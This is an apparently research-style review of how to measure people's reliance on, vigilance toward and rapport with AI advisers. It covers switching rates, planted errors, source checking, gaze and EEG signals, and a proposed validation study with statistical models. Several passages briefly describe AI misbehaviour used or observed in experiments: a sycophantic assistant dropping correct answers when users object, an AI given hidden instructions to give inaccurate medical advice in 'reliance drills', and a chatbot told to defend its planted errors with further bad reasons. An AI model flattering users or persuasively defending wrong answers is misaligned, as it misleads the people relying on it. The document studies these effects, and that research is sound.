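In a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product-development problems, alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot. Expert judges rated the solutions. Compared with people working alone without AI, people working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, and pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher. Participants with AI also felt more enthusiastic and less frustrated than those without it, so better mood and better work went together.

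METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown result is now out of date because it concerned the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for developers from the first study and 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, since many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The original study is still of interest because it showed how wrong the developers were about their own speed, even after finishing the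 work.

Shaw and Nave found a milder version of this gap. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, but their accuracy, averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, rose only from about 46% to 51%. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot had been set to mislead them as when it had been set to help. They were still more often right on the puzzles they felt surer about, but they could not use their confidence to tell when the chatbot was wrong. The pilots who liked their partners and rated their flying higher than their instructors did made a similar mistake.

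Neither 2025 experiment tested whether a person's satisfaction predicts that person's results. At Procter & Gamble, the AI may have improved mood and work separately, so the happiest participants may not have produced the best solutions. METR's result is an average across developers, and those who felt fastest may still have been faster than the rest. To test the link, a researcher would have to compare satisfaction with performance among people who used the same AI on similar tasks.

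### When feelings follow results

The two experiments could be reconciled if working with AI felt good in both but helped in only one. The developers were experts in projects they knew well, which left the AI of early 2025 little to add. The Procter & Gamble participants were working on problems where a chatbot could supply knowledge from outside their own field. People's ratings would then match their results only when the AI was useful. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their tools, tasks and measures of success, so comparing them can't confirm it.

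Feedback should bring people's feelings closer to their results if it is about the thing they are judging. Developers soon see whether a program works but not how long the same task would have taken without AI, so the impression that AI makes them faster can survive hundreds of tasks. In the credit-rating studies, by contrast, people saw how accurate they and the AI had been. In the earlier experiment with consistently wrong assistants, participants learned to resist the assistants only when they were told the right answers.

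Many experiments give people no such opportunity. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from the meta-analysis that found human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone. Most of the studies left out design features that help people learn. Some of the poor judgment in them may therefore reflect how little participants could find out about the AI, and the same may be true of poorly calibrated trust.

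On a hard task, people have more to gain from a good AI, but they are also less able to notice when it is wrong. The very experienced radiologists resisted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, presumably because they could see more in the images. Time pressure also lowered accuracy in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. When the chatbot was wrong, its frequent users got 20.4% of puzzles right with unlimited time, but only 12.1% with 30 seconds.

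People without expertise can still judge an answer that is easy to check. Many people get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, but anyone who tests the common answer of 10 cents for the ball can see that the total comes to $1.20 instead of $1.10. Similarly, the tenant could have checked the assistant's answer about the notice period against one clause of her lease. Suppose two tenants both rate their satisfaction six out of seven, but only one has checked the lease. Only her rating is based on evidence that the answer was right, so an evaluator should record whether people checked before asking how satisfied they were.

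## Which implicit measures could an evaluation record?

A browser log can show whether a tenant reopened her lease after reading the assistant's answer, which is a sign of vigilance, or how actively she looks for errors. It can't show whether she liked the assistant, which is part of rapport. A wrong answer is more dangerous to someone who finds the assistant irritating but never checks its answers than to someone who likes it and looks up every date.

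Most available implicit measures concern vigilance or reliance, and only a few have much to do with rapport. Any measure an evaluation uses has to do more than identify people who accept a lot of advice, because those people will often do well when the AI is good.

### Switching and planted errors

The most direct measure is switching, which is how often people change to the AI's answer after first giving their own. An evaluation should record the two switching rates described earlier, one for right advice and one for wrong.

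An evaluation that counts how often people overrule the AI also needs to record whether the AI was right each time. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on 75% of trials and participants overruled it on 30.5%, with 20.8 of those 30.5 percentage points being rejections of correct advice. They overruled 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they were only a little better than chance at choosing what to reject, although the overall rate might look like healthy scepticism.

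An experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* produced more informative data. Participants gave their own judgment first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted theirs. They then kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong and switched to its answer 59% of the time when it was right. By the earlier formulas, this gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.4, so participants were fairly good at judging advice but somewhat reluctant to accept it. The measure still excludes the 26% of wrong-advice cases in which participants had already made the AI's mistake and so never saw its verdict.

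For answers that are numbers, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes as how far people shift toward the advice on a continuous scale. The usual formula is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the tenant guesses that repainting the flat will cost €600, the assistant estimates €1,000, and she settles on €900. The weight of advice is the €300 she moved divided by the €400 gap between the two estimates, or 0.75. That is a good result if the job costs €1,000 and a bad one if it costs €600, so interpreting this score also requires a known right answer. The score becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator is then close to zero.

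Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know which answers are wrong. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes drills in which an organisation deliberately worsens the advice of an AI system that people already use, and records whether they still try to follow it. The simplest method is to alter the AI's responses by hand, but the organisation can also give the AI a hidden instruction, for example to make a medical assistant give inaccurate advice. Under this proposal, people over-rely if they try to follow advice on a problem that they would have solved better alone. This is narrower than the definition used here, under which someone who could not have solved the problem alone can also over-rely.

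A drill gives strong evidence because it tests the relevant behaviour in its real setting. In a hospital, however, someone must intercept the planted error before it reaches a patient, and staff who know about frequent drills may become more suspicious than they otherwise would be. An evaluator also has to record how the same people treat correct advice, because someone who rejects all advice would pass every drill.

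Planted errors would also make edits more informative. When an AI drafts a letter, software can count the words a person changes before sending it, but that count is a poor measure of vigilance. A tenant might rewrite every sentence because she dislikes the style, yet miss a wrong moving-out date. A better measure would be whether she corrects one wrong date that the researcher planted. She could still miss it because she didn't know the right date, so the researcher should first confirm that she had the lease in front of her.

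### Checking sources

Recording whether people check the AI's answer can be useful even when nobody knows the right answer. The simplest way is to count the pages a person opens after seeing the AI's answer, as the browser extension did in the warm-chatbot study. This is better than asking people afterwards whether they used other sources, a measure Yazan and colleagues criticise as noisy.

A page count is still crude, and in that study it did not predict accuracy. One reason may be that searching does not always lead to the truth. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. They also cite evidence that people tend not to check results that fit their beliefs. A person can therefore check often but miss the answers that most need checking.

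A more useful score would record whether the person opened the source that settles the question, and whether they did so before accepting the answer. For the tenant, that source is the notice clause, and general articles about renting are no substitute. If the researcher has planted some errors, they can also compare how often people check wrong answers and right ones. Someone who checks 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones is probably noticing signs of error, while someone who checks 60% of both has a habit of checking.

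Unlike switching, checking can also reveal possible errors of omission. If the assistant's summary never mentioned repainting, the log would show whether the tenant opened that part of the lease anyway.

People also check more when the source is easy to reach, such as one click away rather than in a filing cabinet. An expert may not need to look anything up, so infrequent checking is a worse sign in a tenant than in a housing lawyer. Checking helps only if the person can understand what they find.

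### Time before accepting

Software can easily record how many seconds a person takes to decide after an answer appears. The evidence doesn't support treating a fast acceptance as careless and a slow one as careful.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave an estimate, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate with a slider. Those who took longer after seeing the recommendation were more likely to revise, and revised further. The time they had spent on the first estimate did not predict whether or how far they revised. The paper warns against concluding that taking longer caused the revisions, because part of the extra time went into deciding whether and how far to move the slider. Even so, treating slowness as a sign of resistance to the AI would have been wrong for these participants.

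*Raising the Stakes* (2025) similarly reports that people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher but tended to accept more wrong advice. Decision time also had opposite relations with accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice, and this pattern changed with the stakes. A single cut-off between "too fast" and "slow enough" would therefore misclassify many people.

The advice also affects how long people take. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer over the most persuasive explanations than over the others, and times in the persuasive conditions varied widely. A person who spends a long time on an answer may be looking for mistakes or taking in a persuasive explanation.

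The time someone takes to accept an answer is more useful for ruling out careful checking than for confirming it. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds to read. Someone who accepts it after ten seconds can't have read it all, let alone checked it. An evaluator could count such acceptances and ignore differences between longer times.

### Wording, and who knows what

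Language is the easiest evidence of rapport to collect, because the transcript already exists. The link between linguistic alignment, the most obvious measure, and felt rapport with an AI is too uncertain to rely on. In the 42-person study mentioned earlier, people mirrored their partner's words more when trust was lower.

Perspective-taking looks more promising, although human raters in Riedl and Weidmann's study barely agreed on which messages showed it. An earlier study of human teams avoided this problem because the researchers knew which facts each person had.

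*Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2023) uses data from 29 five-person teams that tried to solve an invented art theft by text chat. The case had five suspects and six clues. All members of a team received the same one of these clues, and each also received one that no teammate had. Teams differed in who could message whom. After five minutes, each member named a suspect, and the team's score was the share of members who were right.

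Westby and Riedl built a statistical model of each member, using the clues that person had received and the messages they had sent and received. It contained an estimate of the person's own beliefs and a separate estimate of the beliefs of each teammate they could write to. Coders marked every message as a strong or weak yes or no for particular suspects, and each message shifted the relevant estimate. The model then combined the estimates:

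combined belief in a suspect ∝ own belief × (teammate 1's belief)^α × (teammate 2's belief)^α × …

The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 100%. α is how much weight the person gives to what teammates seem to believe. Suppose only two suspects remain. The person's own clues make the first suspect 60% likely, while a teammate's messages suggest 20%. If α is 0, the person ignores the teammate and stays at 60%. If α is 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the first suspect and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the second, so the first suspect's share falls to 27% after scaling.

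The researchers derived two measures of theory of mind from this model. One is the value of α that best explains the suspect each person finally named. Averaged over the team, it accounted for 51% of the variation in team performance, but it is calculated from the same final answers that determine the team's score. Someone whose own clues pointed to the wrong suspect, but who named the right one after hearing from teammates, will get a high α partly because they were right. The measure also cannot serve as an early warning, since it requires the final answer.

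The other measure uses only the messages. For each one, the model calculates how surprising it should be to the recipient, given what the sender could infer about the recipient's beliefs. A message scores low if it repeats a clue that everyone has and high if it passes on a private clue. The average score for the first quarter of a team's messages explained about 8% of the variation in final performance. The amount of communication did not predict performance.

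Westby and Riedl compare the 8% with at most 3% for an established test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. But the 3% comes from more than 1,300 groups doing various tasks, while the 8% comes from 29 teams answering one question. Explaining 8% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. With 29 teams, the 95% confidence interval for a simple correlation of that size runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Westby and Riedl report the link as significant, but a much larger test is needed before treating 8% as an improvement on the eye test.

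Timing also matters, because a high score can be a good sign in the first minute but a bad one in the fifth. Successful teams shared new information early and then repeated it until everyone agreed, while unsuccessful teams were still sending surprising messages near the end.

The measure does not capture whether the teammates liked each other. Despite the paper's title, all the teams consisted of people, and the benefits of adding an AI come from a simulation. To adapt the measure, an evaluator could give each user a few facts that the assistant needs but does not have, such as the contents of the landlord's separate letter about the notice clause. The score would be the number of these facts the user shares before the assistant answers. This would require no subjective ratings, but a user could still score high out of habit, as teammates could in Riedl and Weidmann's study.

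### Challenges and signs of dependence

A transcript also shows how often a person challenges the AI, for example by contradicting it or asking for its source. Challenges reflect vigilance more directly than alignment does, because the person is testing an answer. But some people ask "are you sure?" about everything, so the researcher should compare how often the same person challenges wrong answers and right ones.

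A sycophantic assistant may abandon a correct answer as soon as the user objects, so vigilant users who challenge it often may get worse advice. An evaluation should record the assistant's answer before and after each challenge to avoid attributing the assistant's error to the user.

Researchers have begun to detect signs of dependence in transcripts automatically. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Five people labelled the conversations for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, by which the researchers mean reliance that, for example, becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces a person's autonomy. The researchers then tested how well open language models could reproduce the labels.

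At least one of the behaviours occurred in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. If each message had an independent 9.8% chance of showing such a behaviour, 64% of conversations with ten user messages would contain at least one. A yes-or-no score for a whole conversation therefore partly measures its length, and a rate per message would be fairer.

The language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration. An evaluator has to choose a configuration in advance, so might get worse results. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that results may not generalise for behaviours that occurred in few users. They found observable harm to the user or the user's relationships in 10.5% of conversations, much less often than they found the behaviours.

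This is useful for monitoring companion apps, but it doesn't show whether users accept wrong answers. A person can turn to a chatbot for comfort every night and still check what it says about tax. The most relevant behaviour for decisions is deferring important judgments to the AI, and an evaluation could test whether users who do this are also more likely to follow planted errors.

### Attitudes that people may not report

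An evaluation could also measure a person's attitude toward automation indirectly, before they meet the AI. In an Implicit Association Test, people use two keys to sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. In one round, automation shares a key with good things, and in another it shares a key with bad things. People who associate automation with good things should be faster in the first round. The usual score is the difference between a person's average times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of all their times. For example, averages of 700 and 850 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 300 give a score of 0.5.

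In a 2013 experiment, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues gave people a test of their implicit attitudes toward machines and a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust them. Participants then screened X-ray images with an automated aid. The two measures did not correlate significantly, so the test seems to have measured something that the questionnaire did not. When it was unclear how well the aid was performing, people with more positive implicit attitudes trusted it more, even after accounting for their questionnaire scores. When the aid made obvious errors, people who scored high on both measures trusted it most.

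The outcome in these results was self-reported trust, which is only weakly related to reliance. The test also measures an attitude to automation in general, so it can't show how well someone gets on with a particular assistant. It could still be a useful background measure. If people with positive implicit attitudes report more rapport and also accept more wrong advice, a researcher who hadn't measured those attitudes might blame rapport.

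### Where people look

An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking, often 60 times a second, and the size of their pupils. Researchers count fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, in areas such as the AI's answer and the evidence. They use these measures to infer attention, effort or doubt.

Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, analysed 347 trials from 35 people who reconstructed block structures with an AI's help. Their gaze score was the time spent looking at the AI's suggestion divided by the total time spent looking at the task. They report that, halfway through a trial, they could estimate how closely a person's final answer would match the AI's, even for new users. The estimate also used the person's agreement with the AI before its suggestion appeared, so its accuracy cannot be attributed to gaze alone. They were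 predicting agreement, which is overreliance only when the AI is wrong.

In the experiment that produced these data, people who looked longer at the suggestion agreed with it more. This seems to contradict the eye-tracking studies that Patton averaged, in which people who looked more at the automation trusted it less. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes another study with that result, in which people spent more time watching an automated parking system that they trusted less. Both patterns make sense, because people watch a machine at work to supervise it but read a suggestion to use it. A researcher therefore can't interpret a gaze score without knowing what was on the part of the screen the person looked at.

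Gaze may not reflect what people think. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* found no correlation between how often physicians looked at an AI's explanations and how highly they rated them. According to the study, more robust patterns of eye movement are needed before anyone builds a system that adapts to gaze. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 comparative studies, does not treat longer viewing as evidence of trust or mental effort unless other evidence supports it.

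### Predicting overreliance in new people

An evaluation needs measures that work on people who are new to the researchers. A program trained on someone's eye movements can learn that person's habits, such as reading speed, and will then look more accurate than it would be with a stranger. Two studies from 2026 report results for new participants.

*Eyes Can't Always Tell* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 54 people judged 12 claims as true or false, each with some evidence to read. Four claims came with no AI advice, four with correct advice and four with incorrect advice. Participants looked at the evidence more when the advice was wrong than when the advice was right, which suggests that they noticed a conflict. The researchers then trained several kinds of model on eye-tracking data from all but one participant, tested each model on the one left out, and repeated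 this for each participant.

Most of the models predicted whether an answer was right with about 79% accuracy, but always predicting "right" would have done as well, because participants were right about 79% of the time. The paper nonetheless presents this accuracy as robust information from eye movements. A better guide is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and the seven kinds of model ranged from 49% to 62%.

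The trials with incorrect advice come closest to a test of overreliance. The claims had only two possible answers, so every wrong answer matched the AI's. On these trials, AUC ranged from 46% to 61%, which is little better than guessing. Adding participants' age, AI experience and general trust in technology did not clearly help. Prediction was hard because participants resisted wrong advice 82% of the time, which left only about 40 errors across 54 people with four such trials each.

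In *Do You (Dis)agree With Me?*, Selim, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether 30 people agreed with captions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which contained deliberate errors. They measured detection with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of disagreements and the share of agreements that a model identifies correctly.

| What the model used | Whom it was tested on | Balanced accuracy |
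|---|---|---|
| Gaze | New people | 57.0% |
| Gaze | People it had learned from, same settings for everyone | 61.6–63.1% |
| Gaze | People it had learned from, best settings for each | 68.4% |
| Face | New people | 49.9% |
| Guessing | Anyone | 50.0% |

The paper's main result for personal models is 68.4%, but the researchers tried nine combinations of settings for each person and kept the best. Some combinations will do well by chance, so the true figure is probably closer to 62%.

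For a stranger, 57% is too low to be useful. Suppose a user disagrees with ten of an AI's 100 answers, and the model correctly identifies 57% of the disagreements and 57% of the agreements. It will flag about six of the ten disagreements but also about 39 of the 90 agreements, so only about one flag in eight will be right. Asking the user would be easier and more accurate. Detecting disagreement also differs from measuring vigilance, since a person who fails to notice an error will show no disagreement.

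### What brain signals add

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024), 34 people identified objects in noisy images, first alone and then with an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers used EEG to estimate how much mental effort each image required. People relied on the AI appropriately for easy images, and together they did better than either did alone. They tended to rely on it too much for images that required more effort, and explanations did not help.

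This is some of the best evidence that a bodily signal is related to accepting wrong advice. It shows that people are vulnerable when a decision is hard, but it doesn't show that EEG detects deference, because harder images both take more effort and make mistakes more likely. An evaluator could probably get much of the same information by asking people how confident they are in their first answer, or by checking how often other people get that image wrong.

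Other studies have looked for a brain signal of trust itself. Stites and colleagues had people watch a simulated algorithm do a simple letter task and measured the brain's response to its errors. One late response was larger for errors by an algorithm that was right 90% of the time than by one that was right 60% of the time. This probably reflects surprise, because people expect fewer mistakes from a reliable machine. In one of the conditions with the less reliable algorithm, a smaller response was associated with higher trust. An earlier experiment by De Visser and colleagues found the opposite, though it measured a different part of the signal. An evaluator would need to establish which signal to use and whether a larger or smaller response indicates trust. Participants in the Stites study also made no decisions with the algorithm, so the study didn't test whether they would have accepted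 its errors.

Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, recorded EEG and pupil size while 30 people used three music recommenders. Each recommender predicted whether the person would like the next song. One was right 80% of the time, another 50% and the third 20%. People trusted the 80% system most and the 20% system least. Theta-band brain activity was lowest for the 80% system and highest, rather than in between, for the 50% system, although the difference between the 50% and 20% systems could have been chance.

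One explanation is that theta activity reflected uncertainty. A recommender that is wrong 80% of the time is informative once people learn to expect the opposite, and the study's model of their expectations suggests that they did. If theta activity reflects uncertainty, it would not reliably distinguish an untrusted system from an unpredictable one. Pupil size while people saw the prediction did not vary detectably with the system's accuracy. Liking a song is also a matter of taste, so the experiment did not test factual errors such as a wrong notice period.

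A newer idea is to measure how much work people leave to the AI. In *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention*, Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2026) propose two EEG signals, which track where people direct their attention and how much they hold in memory. If someone leaves part of a task to the AI, both signals should fall for that part. They would be a closer measure of vigilance than a response to errors, because they would show whether the person was still doing the task. The method might not work for reading a lease, where attention shifts with every line.

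Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to estimate changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but its signal takes seconds to respond, so it is hard to link a change to one sentence in an answer. The signal is also ambiguous, since more activity could mean doubt, effort or interest.

### Heart rate, skin and synchrony

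Heart rate and skin conductance (a measure of sweating) are easier to record, and a wristband can record both. They mainly show arousal, which rises with distrust but also with stress, exercise or a joke. Stites and colleagues describe a study of people riding in a self-driving golf cart, in which heart rate, behaviour and reported trust showed little agreement. They suggest one reason is that the study measured heart rate over the 20 seconds after an incident, while a person may decide whether to trust a machine in one or two seconds.

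*Physiological Synchrony as a Predictor of Team Performance* (2025) used machine learning to test whether bodily synchrony in pairs can predict how effective they are as a team. The paper presents this as a way to evaluate teams as human-AI collaboration becomes more common. A chatbot has no body, so an evaluation could measure synchrony only between the people in a team that uses an AI. The measure would also need separate testing against overreliance, which is a different outcome from team effectiveness.

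In *Teaming with AI*, Qin and Sajda tested a measure more closely related to coordination. Using data from all-human teams in the virtual spacecraft task described earlier, they trained a model to predict one member's next control movement from the other members' earlier actions and bodily signals. Teams whose members were more predictable performed better. This makes sense when three people steer one vehicle, because each has to anticipate the others. With an AI adviser, though, high predictability could be a bad sign, because a user who always accepts the AI's answer is also easy to predict.

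### Ranking the candidates

The ranking below gives most weight to evidence about right and wrong advice, then to cost and intrusiveness. Switching and responses to planted errors come first because they record reliance directly, which also means they can't serve as measures of rapport. Checking comes next, despite mixed results, because it can show, before the consequences are known, when a person stopped looking for errors. Several low-ranked measures could move up if someone tested them properly.

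Alignment and synchrony are the only measures in the table meant to capture rapport, and there isn't good evidence that either does so in conversations with an AI. For now, evaluators who want to relate rapport to decisions should ask people how the interaction felt and record their checking separately.

| Rank | Measure | What it mainly shows | Evidence on right and wrong advice | Cost | Intrusiveness |
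|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switching, split by whether the advice was right | Reliance | Direct | Low | Low, but people must answer first |
| 2 | Following or correcting planted errors | Reliance and vigilance | Direct for wrong advice; edits little tested | Medium | Medium, because it deceives users |
| 3 | Opening the source that settles the question | Vigilance | Plausible; simple page counts did not predict accuracy | Low | Medium, because it tracks browsing |
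| 4 | Giving the AI facts it lacks | Perspective-taking | Linked to better results, not yet to resisting errors | Medium | Low |
| 5 | Challenging wrong answers more than right ones | Vigilance | Little tested | Low | Low |
| 6 | Time before accepting | Reading, doubt or persuasion | Contradictory; useful for spotting unread answers | Very low | Low |
| 7 | Implicit Association Test | Prior attitude to automation | Linked to reported trust | Low | Medium |
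| 8 | Gaze and pupil size | Attention and effort | Close to guessing for new people | High | High |
| 9 | EEG or fNIRS | Effort, surprise or uncertainty | EEG effort linked to overreliance on hard images | Very high | Very high |
| 10 | Signs of emotional dependence in transcripts | Emotional reliance | Not tested | Medium | High, because the content is private |
| 11 | Linguistic alignment | Possibly rapport | Not tested; may rise when trust falls | Very low | Low |
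| 12 | Heart rate, skin conductance and synchrony | Arousal; possibly rapport between people | Very weak | Medium to high | High |

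## How would one test a rapport measure before relying on it?

Suppose the company behind the tenant's assistant proposes to treat users' adoption of its phrases as a sign of good teamwork. Someone first has to find out whether users who adopt more phrases are better at telling right advice from wrong, or just accept more advice. Good decisions alone won't show which, because both kinds of user will make them as long as the AI is usually right.

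### Designing the study

A validation study could go as follows:

1. Choose two-option questions with known answers, and have a separate group answer them without AI to establish how hard each one is.
2. Write right and wrong advice for each question, in a warm and a plain version that differ only in tone.
3. Ask participants about their knowledge of the subject and their general trust in AI.
4. Randomly give each participant a warm or a plain assistant. Separately, for each question, randomise whether its advice will be right.
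5. Have participants answer each question alone and rate their confidence, then discuss it with the assistant, which doesn't yet reveal its advice.
6. Calculate the candidate signal from that discussion.
7. Show the advice, record the final answer, and score acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

In ordinary use, an AI is more often right on easy questions, so without step 4 we couldn't separate the effect of its correctness from the effect of difficulty. The signal has to be recorded before the advice appears. People argue with answers that look wrong, so a signal recorded afterwards could partly reflect whether the advice was right. The background questions come first for a similar reason, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also measured expertise, familiarity with AI and general trust in automation before its task began.

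Randomly assigning how warm the AI's manner is shows whether warmth changes the signal or people's acceptance of advice. It doesn't randomise the signal itself, so any link between the signal and acceptance is still a correlation. Participants should also fill in a rapport questionnaire at the end, to check whether the signal is related to felt rapport. If it isn't, the signal could still be useful, but calling it a rapport measure would be misleading.

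### What the model separates

The researcher then takes the decisions in which the first answer and the advice differed, and fits this model:

logit P(accept) = b0 + b1·correct + b2·signal + b3·correct×signal

P(accept) is the chance that the person switches to the AI's answer, and logit converts it to log-odds. "Correct" is 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong advice. In the simplest version, "signal" is 1 for high and 0 for low.

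b0 is people's readiness to accept wrong advice when the signal is low, and b1 is how much more readily they accept right advice at that signal level. b2 is the change in readiness to accept wrong advice when the signal is high. b3 is the change in the gap between readiness to accept right advice and readiness to accept wrong advice, so a positive b3 means that a high signal is associated with better discrimination between the two.

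Suppose the researcher tests two signals, A and B. People low on either accept 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice.

| | Low signal | High signal A | High signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 55% | 30% |
| b2 | | 0.61 | −0.44 |
| b3 | | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 60% | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 40% of the time | 60% | 57% | 72% |

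The accuracy figures cover only the disagreements. With two options, a person decides correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. For high signal A and the better AI, accuracy is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 45%, or 69%.

An evaluator who tested only the better AI would conclude that both signals predict success. With the worse AI, people high on signal A do worse than those low on it, while people high on signal B still do much better than those low on it. Signal B therefore indicates better judgement, while signal A indicates only a greater readiness to accept any advice, which the earlier derivation described with a single δ.

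The b3 for signal A isn't exactly zero because equal rises in percentage points are not quite equal in log-odds. In a very large study, even a b3 of 0.09 could be statistically significant, so the researcher should decide in advance how large b3 must be to matter in practice.

### What a count of errors leaves out

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) carried out part of such a study in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They gave 77 people three tasks with a chatbot whose responses contained planted errors, including 11 in a summary of a scientific article and 20 in information for a trip to Copenhagen. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying.

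In the trip-planning task, people who kept more of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who kept fewer did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. But the score counted only errors, and someone who copies whole paragraphs will probably keep more of the correct facts too. Frequent copying could therefore be like signal A, even though it seems a sensible warning sign. If the researchers had also scored the correct facts that people kept, they could have estimated b3.

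The study also gives a reason for caution about treating challenges to the chatbot as a sign of vigilance. In a task ranking survival equipment, one group of nine people paused and questioned the chatbot but tended to adopt its wrong ranking anyway. One participant wrote of a disagreement with the chatbot that "it convinced me". The chatbot had instructions to defend its errors, so when people asked for its reasons, it gave them further bad ones.

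### Difficulty and self-report

Even a large b3 can be misleading if the signal is higher on easy questions. Suppose people accept 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice on easy questions, but 60% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice on hard ones. Suppose also that conversations flow better on easy questions, so these make up 70% of the decisions with a high signal and 30% of those with a low one.

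People will then accept 81% of right advice when the signal is high and 69% when it is low. For wrong advice, the figures are 22% and 38%. This gives a b3 of 1.43, higher than for signal B, even though the signal is unrelated to judgement among equally hard questions.

To control for task difficulty, the statistical model needs a term for difficulty and another for the interaction between difficulty and whether the advice is correct. The interaction is needed because people accept correct advice less often and wrong advice more often when a task is harder. Liu and colleagues, whose participants had 15 minutes for each task, acknowledge that difficulty, time pressure and low motivation could produce some of the behaviours they found.

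The signal should also improve on what people can report themselves. The researcher can first predict acceptance from difficulty, felt rapport and confidence in the first answer, each with its own correct× term, and then add the signal. If predictions for new decisions don't improve, there is little reason to record anyone's gaze or heart rate. Confidence is especially important to include because when the advice is right in a two-option disagreement, the person's first answer was wrong, and they may have been less sure of it. If the signal only reflects this doubt, the researcher could just ask people how confident they are.

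### Differences between people and within a person

A signal can vary between people and from one moment to the next in the same person. To separate these, the researcher replaces each signal value with two numbers, the person's average and the deviation from it. If the tenant asks an average of four questions per clause but six about the notice period, her deviation for that clause is +2. The average and the deviation each get their own b2 and b3.

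A person's average on a measure and their deviation from that average can predict opposite outcomes. People who generally ask more questions may be better at spotting errors, while someone who asks more than they usually do may be confused and about to accept a bad answer. An employer could use the average to decide who needs training, but a tool that warns users during a conversation would need the deviation to be informative. The warm-chatbot study found this kind of difference in how consulting other AI sources related to accuracy.

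### How many people?

b3 is the difference between two effects on acceptance, one for right advice and one for wrong advice. The difference between two independent estimates has four times the variance of their average, so detecting a difference between the effects takes about four times as many decisions as detecting an average rise in acceptance of the same size.

A study would need roughly 50 people for an 80% chance of detecting signal B's b3 of 1.13, and roughly 200 for a b3 half that size. A realistic signal would probably be weaker than B, so 200 is the safer starting point. These estimates assume that half the participants score high on the signal and that each has 12 disagreements with the AI, six where the AI is right and six where it is wrong. They also assume that people's ability to tell right advice from wrong varies by 0.8 in log-odds for reasons unrelated to the signal.

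To get 12 disagreements per person, the researcher needs about 24 questions if people get 60% right alone and half the advice is wrong. A more realistic AI makes this harder. Srinivasan and Thomason gave each participant 30 questions with an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time, so only about nine or eleven of its answers were wrong, and people will already have rejected some of those, or made the same mistake, in their first answers.

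*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had 240 participants, so a study of 200 is feasible, but those participants were split into four conditions of 60. Testing whether a signal works equally well with a warm and a plain assistant means comparing two values of b3, which would again take about four times as many people as estimating one.

### New people, new assistants and later sessions

The next test is whether the signal still works with people, questions and assistants that weren't used to fit the model. Liu and colleagues used a program to find 154 clusters of similar behaviour, then kept the 54 whose overreliance scores were similar in the training and test data. Because they used the test data to choose the clusters, it can't show how well those clusters would work with someone new. The researchers say they had too little data to build a predictive model.

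The new people should include experts. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only two involved people with experience of the subject or of AI. A cut-off that works for tenants could misclassify lawyers. It also may not work for a new assistant. If the new assistant's replies are twice as long, users will take longer to read them and will have more of its words to reuse, even if their judgement is the same.

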